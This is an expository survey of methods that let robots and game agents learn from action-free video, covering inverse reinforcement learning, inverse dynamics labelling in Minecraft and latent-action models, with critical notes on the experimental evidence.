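A learner can practise for millions of steps in simulation, but a physical arm takes about ten steps a second, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) presents MPAIL2, a method that learns within these limits. An earlier version, from *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), learned real-world navigation from a single partial recording but relied on large amounts of simulated practice.

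MPAIL2 trains five neural networks, none of which has any previous training:

- The encoder compresses the camera images and joint readings into a code of 512 numbers.
- The dynamics model predicts the next code from the present code and an action.
- The reward model scores each pair of successive codes.
- The value model estimates how much reward will follow an action in the longer run.
- The policy suggests short sequences of actions.

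The encoder and the dynamics model learn only from the robot's own experience, where the actions are known. The reward model learns to give high scores to the demonstrations and low scores to everything the robot has done so far. A penalty keeps the scores from changing too abruptly. As in MobILE, the robot never has to infer the demonstrator's actions.

To choose an action, the robot considers 512 sequences of seven actions, which cover about 0.7 seconds. Of these, 25 come from the policy, and the rest are random variations on the current plan. The dynamics model predicts where each sequence would lead, and the robot adds up the predicted rewards and the estimated value of what follows. It keeps the 64 best sequences, builds new ones around them and repeats this for five rounds. It then carries out the first action and plans again.

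This planning matters because the reward model keeps changing while the robot learns. The planner can use the latest rewards immediately, whereas the policy takes time to catch up. In a simulated pushing task, after 100 rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts with the planner and 22 per cent with the policy alone. After 500 rounds, when the rewards had settled, it succeeded in 34 per cent with the planner and 63 per cent with the policy alone.

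Han and colleagues also found that the encoder should learn separately from the reward model. When they trained the encoder on rewards as well, the codes for all the demonstrations converged almost to a single point in four of five simulated runs, at least temporarily. The reward model could then not distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour. The average number of successful attempts during training fell from 244 to 100.

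### Pushing, lifting and placing

The researchers used two kinds of robot arm. One pushed a block past a line and put a mug on a plate. The other picked up a small block, lifted it 15 centimetres and put it down past a line. There were ten demonstrations of each block task and 15 of the mug task. The researchers varied the starting positions and, in the mug task, the position of the plate.

MPAIL2 was compared with a version that had no planner and with two methods that received the demonstrator's actions, Diffusion Policy and RLPD. Diffusion Policy is a modern form of behavioural cloning. RLPD combines reinforcement learning with demonstrations and also received a reward, which came from a formula in the pushing task and from a person's labels in the other tasks.

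The experiments on the real arms took more than 96 training runs, three for each method on each task. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. For the learners that practised, "best" is the most successful saved version of the robot's networks and "last" is the final one.

| Task | MPAIL2, best / last | Without the planner, best / last | Behavioural cloning | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
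| Push a block | 100 / 62 | 64 / 34 | 94 | 0 |
| Pick and place a block | 82 / 68 | 16 / 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55 / 35 | 4 / 2 | 34 | 0 |
| Push a block, video-only demonstrations | 63 / 59 | 29 / 26 | 26 | 0 |

The most impressive result is on the pick-and-place task, where MPAIL2 reached 82 per cent after less than 40 minutes of training, including the time to reset the block and update the networks. The clone often missed the block and carried on with the rest of the movement without it. MPAIL2 made the same mistake at first, but after about ten minutes it learned to go back and try again.

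The clone had the demonstrator's actions but could not practise, and its result of 12 per cent shows how little a robot can learn from ten demonstrations without trying the task. The comparison therefore measures the effect of practice as well as the effect of missing actions.

RLPD's score of zero is also weak evidence of what it could do with more practice or a better starting point. In the pick-and-place task, it never touched the block within the time allowed, so it rarely received any reward. Han and colleagues doubled its practice on the pushing task and saw no improvement, but it came second in a simulated pushing task where it received exact positions instead of images. Other researchers who have used it successfully on real robots have nearly always started with a vision network already trained on other images.

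### Choosing the best version afterwards

The researchers saved the networks every ten attempts, tested the saved versions after training and reported the best. They did the same for the other learners that practised. The robot did not learn from these tests, but someone who wanted to use it would have to run them to find the best version.

Choosing the highest score also favours lucky versions. Suppose five saved versions all have a true success rate of 68 per cent, and the researchers test each one 17 times, or about a third of 50 tests divided among three runs. The highest of the five scores will average about 81 per cent through luck alone. Some of MPAIL2's versions probably were better than others, but much of the gap between 82 and 68 per cent could come from luck.

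The best version of MPAIL2 did better than cloning at pushing the block, but the last version did much worse (62 per cent against 94). With the mug, the last version was about level with cloning (35 per cent against 34). At picking and placing, it was still far ahead (68 per cent against 12).

The ranking also depends on whether the best or last versions are compared when a robot that has learned to push the block one way learns to push it the other way. Its best version succeeded 90 per cent of the time, after about 20 minutes of further training, while a robot that started from scratch took about 50 minutes to reach 88 per cent. But its last version scored 64 per cent, against 80 per cent for the robot that started from scratch. In the equivalent pick-and-place test, the robot with earlier training scored 94 per cent with its best version and 47 per cent with its last, against 53 and 43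 per cent for the one that started from scratch.

### What the reward model learned

Unlike the earlier classifier method, MPAIL2 uses its learned reward to plan, which makes it closer to the original idea of inverse reinforcement learning. The reward model may still not describe what the demonstrator wanted. Han and colleagues checked whether it gave higher scores to attempts that left the block closer to the goal. It did, but the scores from untrained networks correlated with the block's distance from the goal about as strongly, sometimes in the wrong direction. This is because almost any calculation based on the image of the table will vary with the block's position. Training made the direction correct every time, but the strength of the correlation isn't evidence that the reward model measures progress.

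They also didn't freeze the finished reward model and use it to train a new robot, which Diwan and colleagues did in simulation. The robot and its reward model always learned together, so it is hard to know whether the reward would be useful without the rest of the system.

In one simulated test, the researchers gave the reward model the current state and action instead of two successive states, estimating the demonstrator's actions from the arm's movement. The robot succeeded just as often. Yang and colleagues' result would lead us to expect this, because the robot's actions were commands to move the gripper in a certain direction, which can largely be inferred from the movement itself. Late in training, the action-based reward ranked the robot's attempts no better than chance, while the state-based reward still had some success. Once the robot moved like the demonstrator, its actions no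 longer indicated which attempts had gone well.

### The people operating the arm

Han and colleagues used teleoperation to make the demonstrations, although they present their method as a way to avoid it. A person steered the arm with a keyboard or a three-dimensional mouse. The researchers withheld the commands from MPAIL2 but gave them to the clone and to RLPD.

This made the task easier, which the success rates don't reflect. The demonstrator and the learner had the same arm and gripper, so the robot could make every movement in the recordings. The cameras were also in the same places, so a successful attempt by the robot would look almost the same as a demonstration.

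The video-only test relaxed this only slightly. The demonstrations contained only footage from a fixed camera beside the table, without joint readings or images from the robot's wrist camera. MPAIL2 still succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts with its best version and 59 per cent with its last. But the video showed the robot pushing the block, filmed by the same camera the robot used when it practised. A video of a person doing the job would show a hand instead of a gripper, probably from a different angle.

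## Minecraft videos: inferring the missing key presses

In a computer game, a learner can use the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person, which removes the difference between a human hand and a robot's gripper. But the actions are still missing, because few of the enormous number of Minecraft videos online come with a record of the keys the players pressed.

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), a project at OpenAI, set out to infer the key presses missing from Minecraft videos. In the game, players collect materials from a landscape made of blocks and turn them into tools and buildings. A learner that practised at random would make almost no progress. To collect a single log, a player facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for three seconds, or 60 frames. A learner that pressed the button at random in half of all frames would have about a one in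 a billion billion chance of holding it that long.

The method has five steps:

1. Pay people to play while a program records the screen and their inputs.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on these recordings, so that it can infer the inputs from the video.
3. Use the model to label the online videos.
4. Train a policy on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.
5. Fine-tune the policy on a narrower set of recordings or with reinforcement learning.

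Steps 2 to 4 resemble Torabi, Warnell and Stone's method, but use recordings of paid players instead of the learner's own practice. Paid players reach the parts of the game that matter. They also play more like the people in the videos than the learner does, which helps when the video doesn't make the action clear.

### What the recordings cost

Baker and colleagues recruited players on a freelancing site and paid them $20 an hour, at first to play normally. They also searched the web and found about 270,000 hours of video, much of which showed logos, the player's face or the wrong version of the game. To filter it, they paid workers to label 8,800 still images as clean or unclean, then trained a classifier on the labels.

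| Data | Hours | Where the actions came from | Approximate cost of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos before filtering | 270,000 | None | None |
| Online videos after filtering | 70,000 | Inverse dynamics model | $320 to sort the images |
| Paid play for training the inverse dynamics model | 1,962 | Recorded | $40,000 |
| Paid play in which people built a house | 420 | Recorded | $8,000 |

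The model therefore labelled about 36 hours of video for every hour of paid play it learned from. Paying players to record all 70,000 hours at $20 an hour would have cost $1.4 million. The project spent about $160,000 on players, including for recordings it didn't use.

### Why a past action is easier to infer than the next one is to choose

The inverse dynamics model receives 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of video, and estimates the player's inputs at every frame. Baker and colleagues kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames, so except at the very beginning and end of a video, every label draws on at least 1.6 seconds of video on each side. This includes later frames, which a policy doesn't have when it chooses an action.

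The traveller at the fork takes the road on eight mornings out of ten, so a learner that sees her only at the fork can predict her choice correctly at most 80 per cent of the time, however much data it has. A learner that also sees the next picture can be right every time, because it shows either paving or mud under her feet.

Inferring a key press from video also usually requires learning a simpler rule than choosing which key to press. In Minecraft, the W key moves the player forward whether she is running from a zombie or walking to a tree, so a model can infer the key just by recognising forward movement. A policy that chooses when to press W has to learn how players respond to zombies and trees.

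In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026) identify these as the two reasons why inferring actions takes less labelled data. The advantage is not obvious, because an inverse dynamics model has twice as many inputs as a policy. Morin and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited unlabelled video, the final policy's error is on average no larger than the inverse dynamics model's. In Minecraft, Baker and colleagues found that their inverse dynamics model was about 100 times as data-efficient as a behavioural clone trained on the same recordings.

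### How far to trust the labels

On paid recordings kept out of training, the model got 90.6 per cent of key presses right and explained 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movement. Nobody could check its accuracy on the online videos, because the true inputs were unknown.

A single accuracy figure for all keys can hide failures on the rare ones. If players press a key in one frame out of a hundred, a model that never predicts it is right about that key in 99 per cent of frames. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) measured each key separately in the racing game Trackmania. Its best model was 94 per cent accurate overall. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed presses and false alarms, was 0.92 for accelerating but only 0.69 for braking.

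Some of its mistakes were unavoidable, such as missing a player who brakes while the car is in the air, which has no immediate visible effect. Steering into a wall also changes little except the angle of the wheels. Missing a press does no harm if the press has no effect at all, but some presses have effects that appear later, such as using up a limited supply.

Pillai and colleagues also found that their model did only slightly better than a network trained to play the game, which has to predict the keys without seeing what happens next. They suspect that their model had partly learned what players usually do instead of inferring the keys from the video. The guesses about the ball sorter's grip had the same weakness. Pillai and colleagues trained on only about 25 minutes of Trackmania, so more data would probably help, but it wouldn't let the model detect key presses that have no visible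 effect.

### From chopping trees to finding diamonds

Baker and colleagues trained the policy on the 70,000 labelled hours, which took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. They had to remove many frames in which the player did nothing, because early versions of the policy often did nothing in 95 per cent of frames, compared with about 35 per cent for people.

The finished clone could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and turn logs into planks. It also made crafting tables, which players need for most tools, but averaged only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further training on videos of people starting a new game improved these skills. Training on the house-building recordings taught it to make wooden and stone tools.

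For the hardest test, obtaining a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, the group used reinforcement learning. They took the clone trained on new-game videos and had it play about 1.4 million games. A penalty kept it close to the original clone, because without the penalty it lost skills before it could use them. An agent that started with random behaviour earned almost no reward.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Fine-tuned agent | Paid players |
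|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

### How few labelled hours would have been enough

Baker and colleagues tested how much paid play the method needs by training inverse dynamics models on different amounts of it. They used each model to label the same set of about 3,000 hours of new-game videos, then trained a clone on each set of labels. With less than 10 hours of paid play, the clones crafted nothing. They made crafting tables only with 50 hours or more, and improved little or not at all after 100 hours.

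A hundred hours of labelled video would have cost $2,000 instead of $40,000, and would have raised the ratio of unlabelled to labelled video from 36 to 700. Baker and colleagues think they could have obtained most of their results this way. But they didn't repeat the full training or the search for diamonds with the smaller set of labels, and rare actions late in the game may need more examples.

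Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, found a similar figure with a different method. Their system, Dreamer 4, learns a *world model* instead of labeling videos. The model predicts a video's next frames from the earlier ones and the player's inputs. They trained it on 2,541 hours of the paid Minecraft recordings but withheld the actions for most of them.

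They scored the predictions with PSNR and SSIM, two standard measures of how closely one picture matches another. On their scale, 0 per cent is the score of a model trained with no actions and 100 per cent is the score of one trained with all of them. With actions for 10 hours of video, Dreamer 4 reached 53 per cent on PSNR and 75 per cent on SSIM. With 100 hours, it reached 85 per cent and 100 per cent. The predictions covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, so these scores are weak evidence about inputs with small or delayed effects.

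The model's knowledge of the controls also carried over to parts of the game it had seen only in video without actions. When it had actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it reached 76 per cent in an underworld of lava and 80 per cent in a region of black towers.

Dreamer 4, which practised inside its world model, was also the first agent to find diamonds without practising in the real game. It found them in 0.7 per cent of hour-long games. But this agent had the actions for all 2,541 hours, so its success isn't evidence that actions for 100 hours would be enough to find diamonds. Hafner and colleagues say that it used 100 times less data than VPT, but they count the 270,000 hours of video before filtering. VPT trained on 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4.

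One of their comparisons casts doubt on whether online videos are needed. A clone trained directly on the paid recordings did better than VPT's clone, which had learned from the labelled online videos. Baker and colleagues had argued that paid recordings are far more useful for training an inverse dynamics model than for training a clone directly. However, the newer clone used a more modern training method and only the parts of the recordings relevant to its tasks. Nobody trained a clone on the labelled online videos in the same way, so the comparison doesn't show whether those videos are needed.

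### Other games and other sources of labels

Baker and colleagues' inverse dynamics model worked only for Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) presents a single model for many games, including games it hasn't seen. Pillai and colleagues report that the model got 63 per cent of keyboard inputs right in one unfamiliar game and 28 per cent in another.

Some players display a picture of a game controller in the corner of their videos, with buttons that light up as they press them. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of such videos and trained a network to read the buttons from the picture. The network identified the buttons correctly about 96 per cent of the time but was less accurate on the joysticks. This method can recover even a button press that has no effect in the game.

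They kept 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games and trained a behavioural clone on it. They covered the controller shown in the training videos, because the clone might otherwise have relied on the lit buttons, as the driver's clone relied on the dashboard light. When they adapted the clone to games it hadn't seen, it did up to 52 per cent better than a network trained from scratch on the same data.

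The company Standard Intelligence applied the VPT method to ordinary computer use. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company reports that it trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of paid recordings, used it to label 11 million hours of screen video, and then trained a policy on part of the labelled video. On tests of mouse control, inferred labels gave better results than the paid recordings. On typing, the policy improved more slowly with inferred labels, which the company attributes to labelling errors.

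Other researchers still prefer to record the inputs. In *AceAction-5M*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 5,000 hours of play with keyboard and mouse actions from 42 games, including 113 hours of Minecraft from VPT. In *GameWAM*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a new Minecraft agent on the original paid recordings.

### A reward written by hand

VPT recovers the players' actions but not their goals, such as whether someone was digging for diamonds or clearing the ground for a castle. The clone behaves like a typical player, and to make it pursue a particular goal, Baker and colleagues had to write the reward function themselves.

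The scoring was based on a list of everything a player needs to make a diamond pickaxe, and roughly how much of it. Each log was worth 1/8 of a point, up to eight logs. An iron pickaxe was worth 4 points, each diamond 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8. Collecting everything on the list, including one diamond pickaxe, would earn 40 points. The best agent averaged about 25.

Even this detailed list could mislead the agent. After making a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to earn points for stone is to dig straight down, but the agent then leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe. Dreamer 4 also depended on goals chosen by people. Hafner and colleagues turned the events logged in the recordings into rewards for 20 tasks, and gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading to diamonds.

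### Why Minecraft is a favourable case

Baker and colleagues searched for videos of the standard computer version of Minecraft and tried to exclude consoles and phones, so everyone in the filtered videos was playing much the same game. When the model inferred "forward" or "attack", the learner could therefore take the same action. In the NitroGen videos, players had different joystick sensitivities and sometimes reassigned the buttons, so the same input could have different effects.

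Minecraft's screen also shows most of the state, including the player's health, hunger and the inventory items within easy reach. It doesn't show what is behind the player or, usually, the rest of the inventory. Most inputs have an effect within a few frames. For example, the view turns with the mouse, and the player's hand swings when she attacks.

Key presses are harder to infer from videos of ordinary computer use. When someone copies text, nothing on the screen may change until they paste it, perhaps minutes later. Standard Intelligence's model therefore needs a much longer stretch of video than the 6.4 seconds that were enough for Minecraft.

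## Videos of people: a different body and no shared actions

The Minecraft model could recover the missing actions because they were key presses that the learner could make too. When a person lifts a cup, her actions are signals to the muscles of her arm and hand. A robot has no such muscles, so even a perfect record of those signals wouldn't specify how to move a two-fingered gripper.

The states may not match either. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person will probably scoop up all five at once, while a gripper may have to move them one by one. A robot rewarded for reproducing the person's successive states would try to hold all five pens at once, which its body can't do. Working out which states and actions of one body count as equivalent to those of another is called the *correspondence problem*.

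The direct approach is to convert the person's movements into robot commands. Software estimates the hand's path from the video, aligns it with the robot's coordinates and works out which commands would move the gripper along a similar path. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *WALA*, point out that this takes a lot of resources and that errors accumulate with each step.

Two other approaches avoid the conversion. One uses the videos to learn a reward function that doesn't depend on the body performing the task, and the robot then finds its own way to earn the reward. The other learns to encode what changes between two frames, then uses a few robot demonstrations to learn to translate that code into commands.

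### A reward that ignores where the video came from

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) builds on GAIL, which rewards a learner when a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL fails when the two appear in different scenes, because the classifier can tell them apart by the background colour, so the learner earns a low reward whatever it does.

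Stadie and colleagues therefore divided the network into three parts. The first turns each image into a list of numbers. From those numbers, the second predicts whether the behaviour is skilled, and the third predicts which scene the image came from. Training improves both predictions, but it also adjusts the first part to make the third fail, so the numbers contain as little information as possible about the scene.

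The method also needs recordings of unskilled behaviour in the demonstrator's scene. Otherwise, all the skilled behaviour would come from one scene and all the unskilled behaviour from the other, and hiding the scene would hide the skill as well.

The method was tested on three simple simulated tasks, which were moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the demonstrator's and learner's camera angles differed by about 40 degrees. In the reaching task, their arms also had different lengths. For the pendulum, only the colour changed, because the method failed when the camera moved. The learner found reasonable policies for all three tasks. Hiding the scene was essential, but hiding it too aggressively destroyed information needed for the reward.

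The largest difference between bodies in these tests was in arm length, a much smaller difference than that between a hand and a gripper.

### Rewarding progress

Zakka and colleagues tried much larger differences. Their method relies on different bodies passing through some of the same stages of a task, such as one pen in the cup, then two. They train an encoder, a network that turns each video frame into 32 numbers, by a technique called *temporal cycle-consistency*:

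1. Pick a frame from one video, say frame 30.
2. Find the most similar frame in a second video, as measured by the encoder's numbers.
3. From there, find the most similar frame in the first video.
4. Penalise the encoder by the square of the distance from the starting frame. Returning to frame 34 costs 4², or 16.

In practice, the second and third steps use weighted averages of similar frames, so that small changes to the encoder produce small changes in the penalty. The round trip ends where it started when the numbers describe progress through the task. If they mainly described the hand or gripper, frames from different videos would match poorly and the trip would often end in the wrong place. Nobody has to label which frames correspond or which body appears in each video.

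The reward for a state s is then

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

Here φ(s) is the list of numbers for the current image, g is the average of these lists over the final frames of all the videos, and κ sets the scale. The reward is zero when the scene matches the finished task and becomes more negative the further the scene is from that match.

The main test used a flat simulated world in which an agent sweeps three objects into a zone. The agent's body was a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick took 48 steps on average to finish, and the gripper took 111. Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three bodies, then used the learned reward to train the fourth. That body learned significantly better with this reward than with other learned rewards.

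They also learned a reward from videos of real people and used it to teach a simulated robot arm to push an object. The arm needed less practice than with an earlier method, which required people to pair matching frames by hand. They did not test this on a real robot.

This method produces a lasting reward function, but it measures only how much the scene resembles the finished task. Suppose the videos show a person carrying a full glass slowly across a room. The reward stays negative until the glass arrives, so a robot does best by hurrying. The reward reflects the person's care not to spill only if a spill changes the encoder's output in a way that lowers the reward. The encoder was not trained on any spills, because every training video shows a success.

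*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) adds human feedback to handle videos that include failures. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) trains simulated robots on a range of manipulation tasks with the same form of reward and no other. In all these methods, the robot still has to learn by trial and error how to earn the reward.

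### A code for what changed

Latent-action methods replace most of that trial and error with imitation. They begin with two networks that train together on video without action labels:

- The *encoder* receives two frames and compresses the change between them into a short code, the latent action.
- The *predictor* receives the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame.

Training reduces the difference between the reconstructed frame and the real one. The earlier frame already shows the table and the cup, so the code only has to record what changed, such as the cup rising two centimetres.

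The code must be too small to hold a copy of the later frame but large enough to describe fine movements. Hsu and Stone (2026), in *ELA*, built codes from 16 parts. On two simulated tasks, a robot succeeded 47 per cent of the time when each part had 625 possible values, 83 per cent when it had 6,561, and 57 per cent when it had 16,807.

The encoder needs a later frame, which a robot choosing its next move doesn't have, so a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame. This is behavioural cloning with codes in place of actions. Finally, a *decoder* learns to turn codes into commands, using a few robot demonstrations with recorded actions.

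The human videos help if a person lifting a cup and a gripper lifting one get the same code. The decoder can then pair that code with the command to raise the gripper. The basic training doesn't guarantee this match, but a small code encourages it because the predictor can use one rule for both kinds of lift.

Most of this work recovers no reward function, so the policy has the same weakness as ordinary behavioural cloning when the situation changes.

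### A head turn that looks like a push

Many videos of people at work come from cameras worn on the head. If the wearer turns left, a cup on the table moves right in the image, as it might if she pushed it. The predictor needs information about the shift in both cases, so the encoder can reduce its training error by giving the two movements similar codes. A policy trained on those codes may push the cup when a person would only have looked away. Changes in lighting and movement in the background cause the same problem.

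Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *GeoLAM*, reduce the problem without any recorded human movements. They use a separate, already trained network to track points through the video, then subtract the median shift from every point's movement across the image. For example, if most points shift 30 pixels to the right and those on the hand shift 45, the camera probably accounts for 30 and the hand for 15. The encoder then has to produce codes from which a small network can predict the remaining movements and estimated 3D movements. Subtracting the median would work badly if a moving object filled most of the picture.

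*EgoLAM* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded movements of the wearer's wrists and head. During training, the predictor receives the head movement directly, so the code doesn't need to include it. One small network is trained to recover the wrist movement from the code. Another is trained to recover the head movement, while the encoder is trained to make it fail, a technique that Stadie and colleagues used to hide the scene. Once trained, the encoder needs only two video frames.

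Ding and colleagues trained eight latent-action models on the same pool of about 1,057 hours of video, mostly of people, and tested them in two ways. The first test measures how much of the variation in wrist movement can be recovered from a model's code, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the second, they distorted a copy of a frame to mimic camera movement and compared the resulting change in the code with the change for a real pair of frames. A score above 1 means the typical distortion affected the code more than the typical real change did.

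The table shows five of the models. LAPA and Moto learn mainly by reconstructing what the video shows, while LAOM also learns from some recorded actions.

| Model | Wrist movement recovered | Response to false camera movement |
|---|---|---|
| LAPA | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| Moto | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| LAOM | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| GeoLAM | 0.43 | 1.10 |
| EgoLAM | 0.53 | 0.77 |

All the models except EgoLAM scored above 1 on the second test. LAOM's codes identified the type of human action 71 per cent of the time, even though they contained almost no recoverable information about wrist movement. A rising cup is enough to identify a lift, but it doesn't show which hand lifted the cup or how the wrist turned, and a robot needs to know both.

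Both tests give EgoLAM an advantage, because it trained on wrist measurements and on similarly distorted images. When it trained without the distorted images, its score on the second test rose from 0.77 to 1.13. A comparison using real head turns is more convincing. During small turns, EgoLAM and LAPA had similar errors in estimating wrist displacement (2.7 and 2.8 centimetres). During large turns, EgoLAM's error was 5.5 centimetres and LAPA's was 9.6.

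### Forty-one design choices

Research groups usually test latent-action methods on different tasks with different training data, which makes their results hard to compare. In *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 design choices under the same conditions. For each one, they trained an encoder on video, used it to fine-tune a vision-language model (a large network that handles images and text), and then trained that model on robot demonstrations.

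The comparison used three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO has tasks for one robot arm, LIBERO-Plus starts the arm in unfamiliar positions, and RoboTwin 2.0 has tasks for two arms. LAPO, an early encoder and predictor trained on unprocessed video frames, had the highest average success rate across the three, at 73.3 per cent. A simpler method, which encodes the difference between an existing vision network's representations of the two frames, averaged 72.8 per cent.

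Codes based on *optical flow*, an estimate of how each part of the image moves, scored only about 64 per cent. Adding optical flow to LAPO as an extra training signal reduced its score to 69.1 per cent.

The method used to restrict the code made little difference on LIBERO, where the averages ranged from 90.8 to 91.5 per cent. It mattered more when the arm started in an unfamiliar position, where codes chosen from a fixed list of values gave 51.7 per cent and codes with no added restriction gave 44.5 per cent.

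A code of 32 numbers worked best overall. Eight numbers were enough for one arm, but they scored 80.2 per cent on the two-arm tasks, compared with 85.6 per cent for 32 numbers.

Bu and colleagues also looked for a way to choose an encoder without training a whole robot policy. Encoders that allowed better reconstruction of the later frame tended to produce more successful robots. Reconstruction quality was a more consistent guide than how well a small network could predict the robot's actions from the code, but neither measure reliably identified the best encoder.

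These findings seem to conflict with those of Xie and Ding, whose encoders benefited from extra information about movement. The likely reason is that Bu and colleagues compared the designs on footage of simulated robots rather than video from head-mounted cameras. If the camera hardly moves, good reconstruction depends mostly on capturing the robot's movement, and correcting for camera motion adds little. LAPO's success may therefore not carry over to videos of people.

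Bu and colleagues compared two versions of the same robot model on a real arm. The version that had first learned to predict latent actions succeeded in 317 of 400 attempts over four tasks, and the other succeeded in 259. The latent-action version also learned faster, averaging 85 per cent after 10,000 steps of training on robot demonstrations, while the other reached 76 per cent after 40,000.

### From human video to a working robot

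Xie and colleagues trained their encoder only on videos of people, 19,860 hours in total, without action labels. They then used it to train a robot policy on 100 demonstrations of putting a bowl on a plate. In familiar scenes, the policy succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts, the same as Fast-WAM, a robot model without latent actions. When the researchers changed the bowl or the background, their policy succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and Fast-WAM in 65 per cent.

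Those percentages are 18 and 13 successes out of 20. If the two systems were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight. In simulation, where both had far more evaluations, GeoLAM's advantage was less than one percentage point on each of two benchmarks. The systems also differ in ways other than their use of human video, so the real-robot test doesn't isolate the effect of using it.

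Hsu and Stone's experiment is a closer test of what human videos add. For each of five tasks, they gave the robot ten robot demonstrations with recorded actions and 40 videos of people doing the task. They compared it with a robot that learned from the ten robot demonstrations alone, using Diffusion Policy, the form of behavioural cloning that Han and colleagues used. Each robot attempted each task 20 times.

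| Task | Robot demonstrations only | With human videos |
|---|---|---|
| Put food on a plate | 60% | 95% |
| Move food from a cabinet to a plate | 55% | 80% |
| Stack bowls | 40% | 70% |
| Pour into a bowl | 50% | 75% |
| Open an oven | 35% | 30% |
| Average | 48% | 70% |

The videos helped with every task except opening the oven. Hsu and Stone attribute this to the precise, continuous control that the door requires, which their encoder couldn't learn from ordinary videos of people.

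Four earlier latent-action models did worse than using no human videos, with average success rates of 8 to 33 per cent. Three of them had trained on more than a million recordings, compared with 250 for Hsu and Stone's. Hsu and Stone point out that a code is useful only if the policy can predict it from the current image and the decoder can turn it into accurate commands. The earlier methods fix the code first and then train the policy to predict it, so a code that works well for reconstructing video may be hard to predict or decode.

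Hsu and Stone train the encoder, policy and decoder together. This creates a different danger, that the encoder may learn a code that never changes, which is the easiest to predict but contains no information. To avoid this, they update the encoder and the policy in turn and tie both to the output of an existing vision network. Without that tie, the success rate on a subset of the tasks fell from 83 to 45 per cent.

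### What a few labelled actions add

The decoder always needs some robot data with recorded actions. In simulation, Hsu and Stone used 50 robot demonstrations per task and varied how many included actions. When only five did, ordinary cloning succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Using latent actions to learn from the other 45 as well raised this to 54 per cent. For another type of robot model, which also predicts future images, the figure rose from 19 to 59 per cent.

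Action labels can also help shape the code itself. Lyu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *LAFP*, studied this in 16 video games, with labels for about 10 per cent of the frames. Using the labels to train the encoder as well as the decoder raised their method's success rate by 10.3 percentage points on average, but LAOM's by only 1.2 points.

They attribute the difference to how the policy learns the codes. At a fork where players go left and right equally often, a policy trained to minimise its average error predicts a code halfway between the codes for left and right, which may not stand for any useful action. Lyu and colleagues' policy learns the whole range of likely codes and picks one, so it preserves more of the structure the encoder learned from the labels.

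Ten per cent of the frames can still be a lot of data. Lyu and colleagues had about 2.6 million frames per game, so they labelled roughly 260,000. A robot arm that takes ten steps a second would need more than seven hours of demonstrations to produce that many steps.

Bu and colleagues found that labels helped less when they had plenty of robot data for the final stage. Including real actions while fine-tuning the vision-language model raised the average success rate from 71.1 to 72.1 per cent. Both figures are for whichever way of using the codes worked best in that case.

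### The cost of collecting demonstrations

Teleoperation produces the most useful data because it records commands that the robot can repeat, but every hour of it requires both a person and a robot, while video needs only a person and a camera. If camera wearers earned the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players, the 19,860 hours in Xie and colleagues' collection would cost about $400,000 in wages. The researchers instead used existing collections, and about half of the footage came from Build AI's Egocentric-10K.

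The trained robot in that study took 17 seconds to move the bowl. If the demonstrations took about as long, all 100 together contained less than half an hour of movement, not counting the time to reset the table. The study would then have used roughly 40,000 hours of human video for each hour of robot data, compared with 36 hours of online video for each hour of paid play in the Minecraft project. But the robot demonstrations covered a single task, while the 19,860 hours of human video cover a wide range of activities and can be reused for other tasks.

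Adding measurements to the video takes extra equipment or computation. Ding and colleagues relied on annotated hand and head positions, which somebody has to record with extra sensors or estimate from the images. Xie and colleagues avoided those annotations but needed another network to estimate movement during training, and trained their models on 64 graphics processors.

Another option is to have the demonstrator use a tool that works like a robot's hand. Bu and colleagues mention the Universal Manipulation Interface, a handheld gripper with a camera, as a low-cost way of collecting data. A person using it has to pick up the pens much as a robot would, so the recordings are easier to convert into robot actions. But people have to do the task with an unfamiliar tool, which rules out using videos of their ordinary work.

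Datasets with recorded actions can also be large. Xie and colleagues cite a July 2026 project by Xiaomi's robotics team that used more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories with recorded actions, about five times the hours of human video in Xie and colleagues' own collection.

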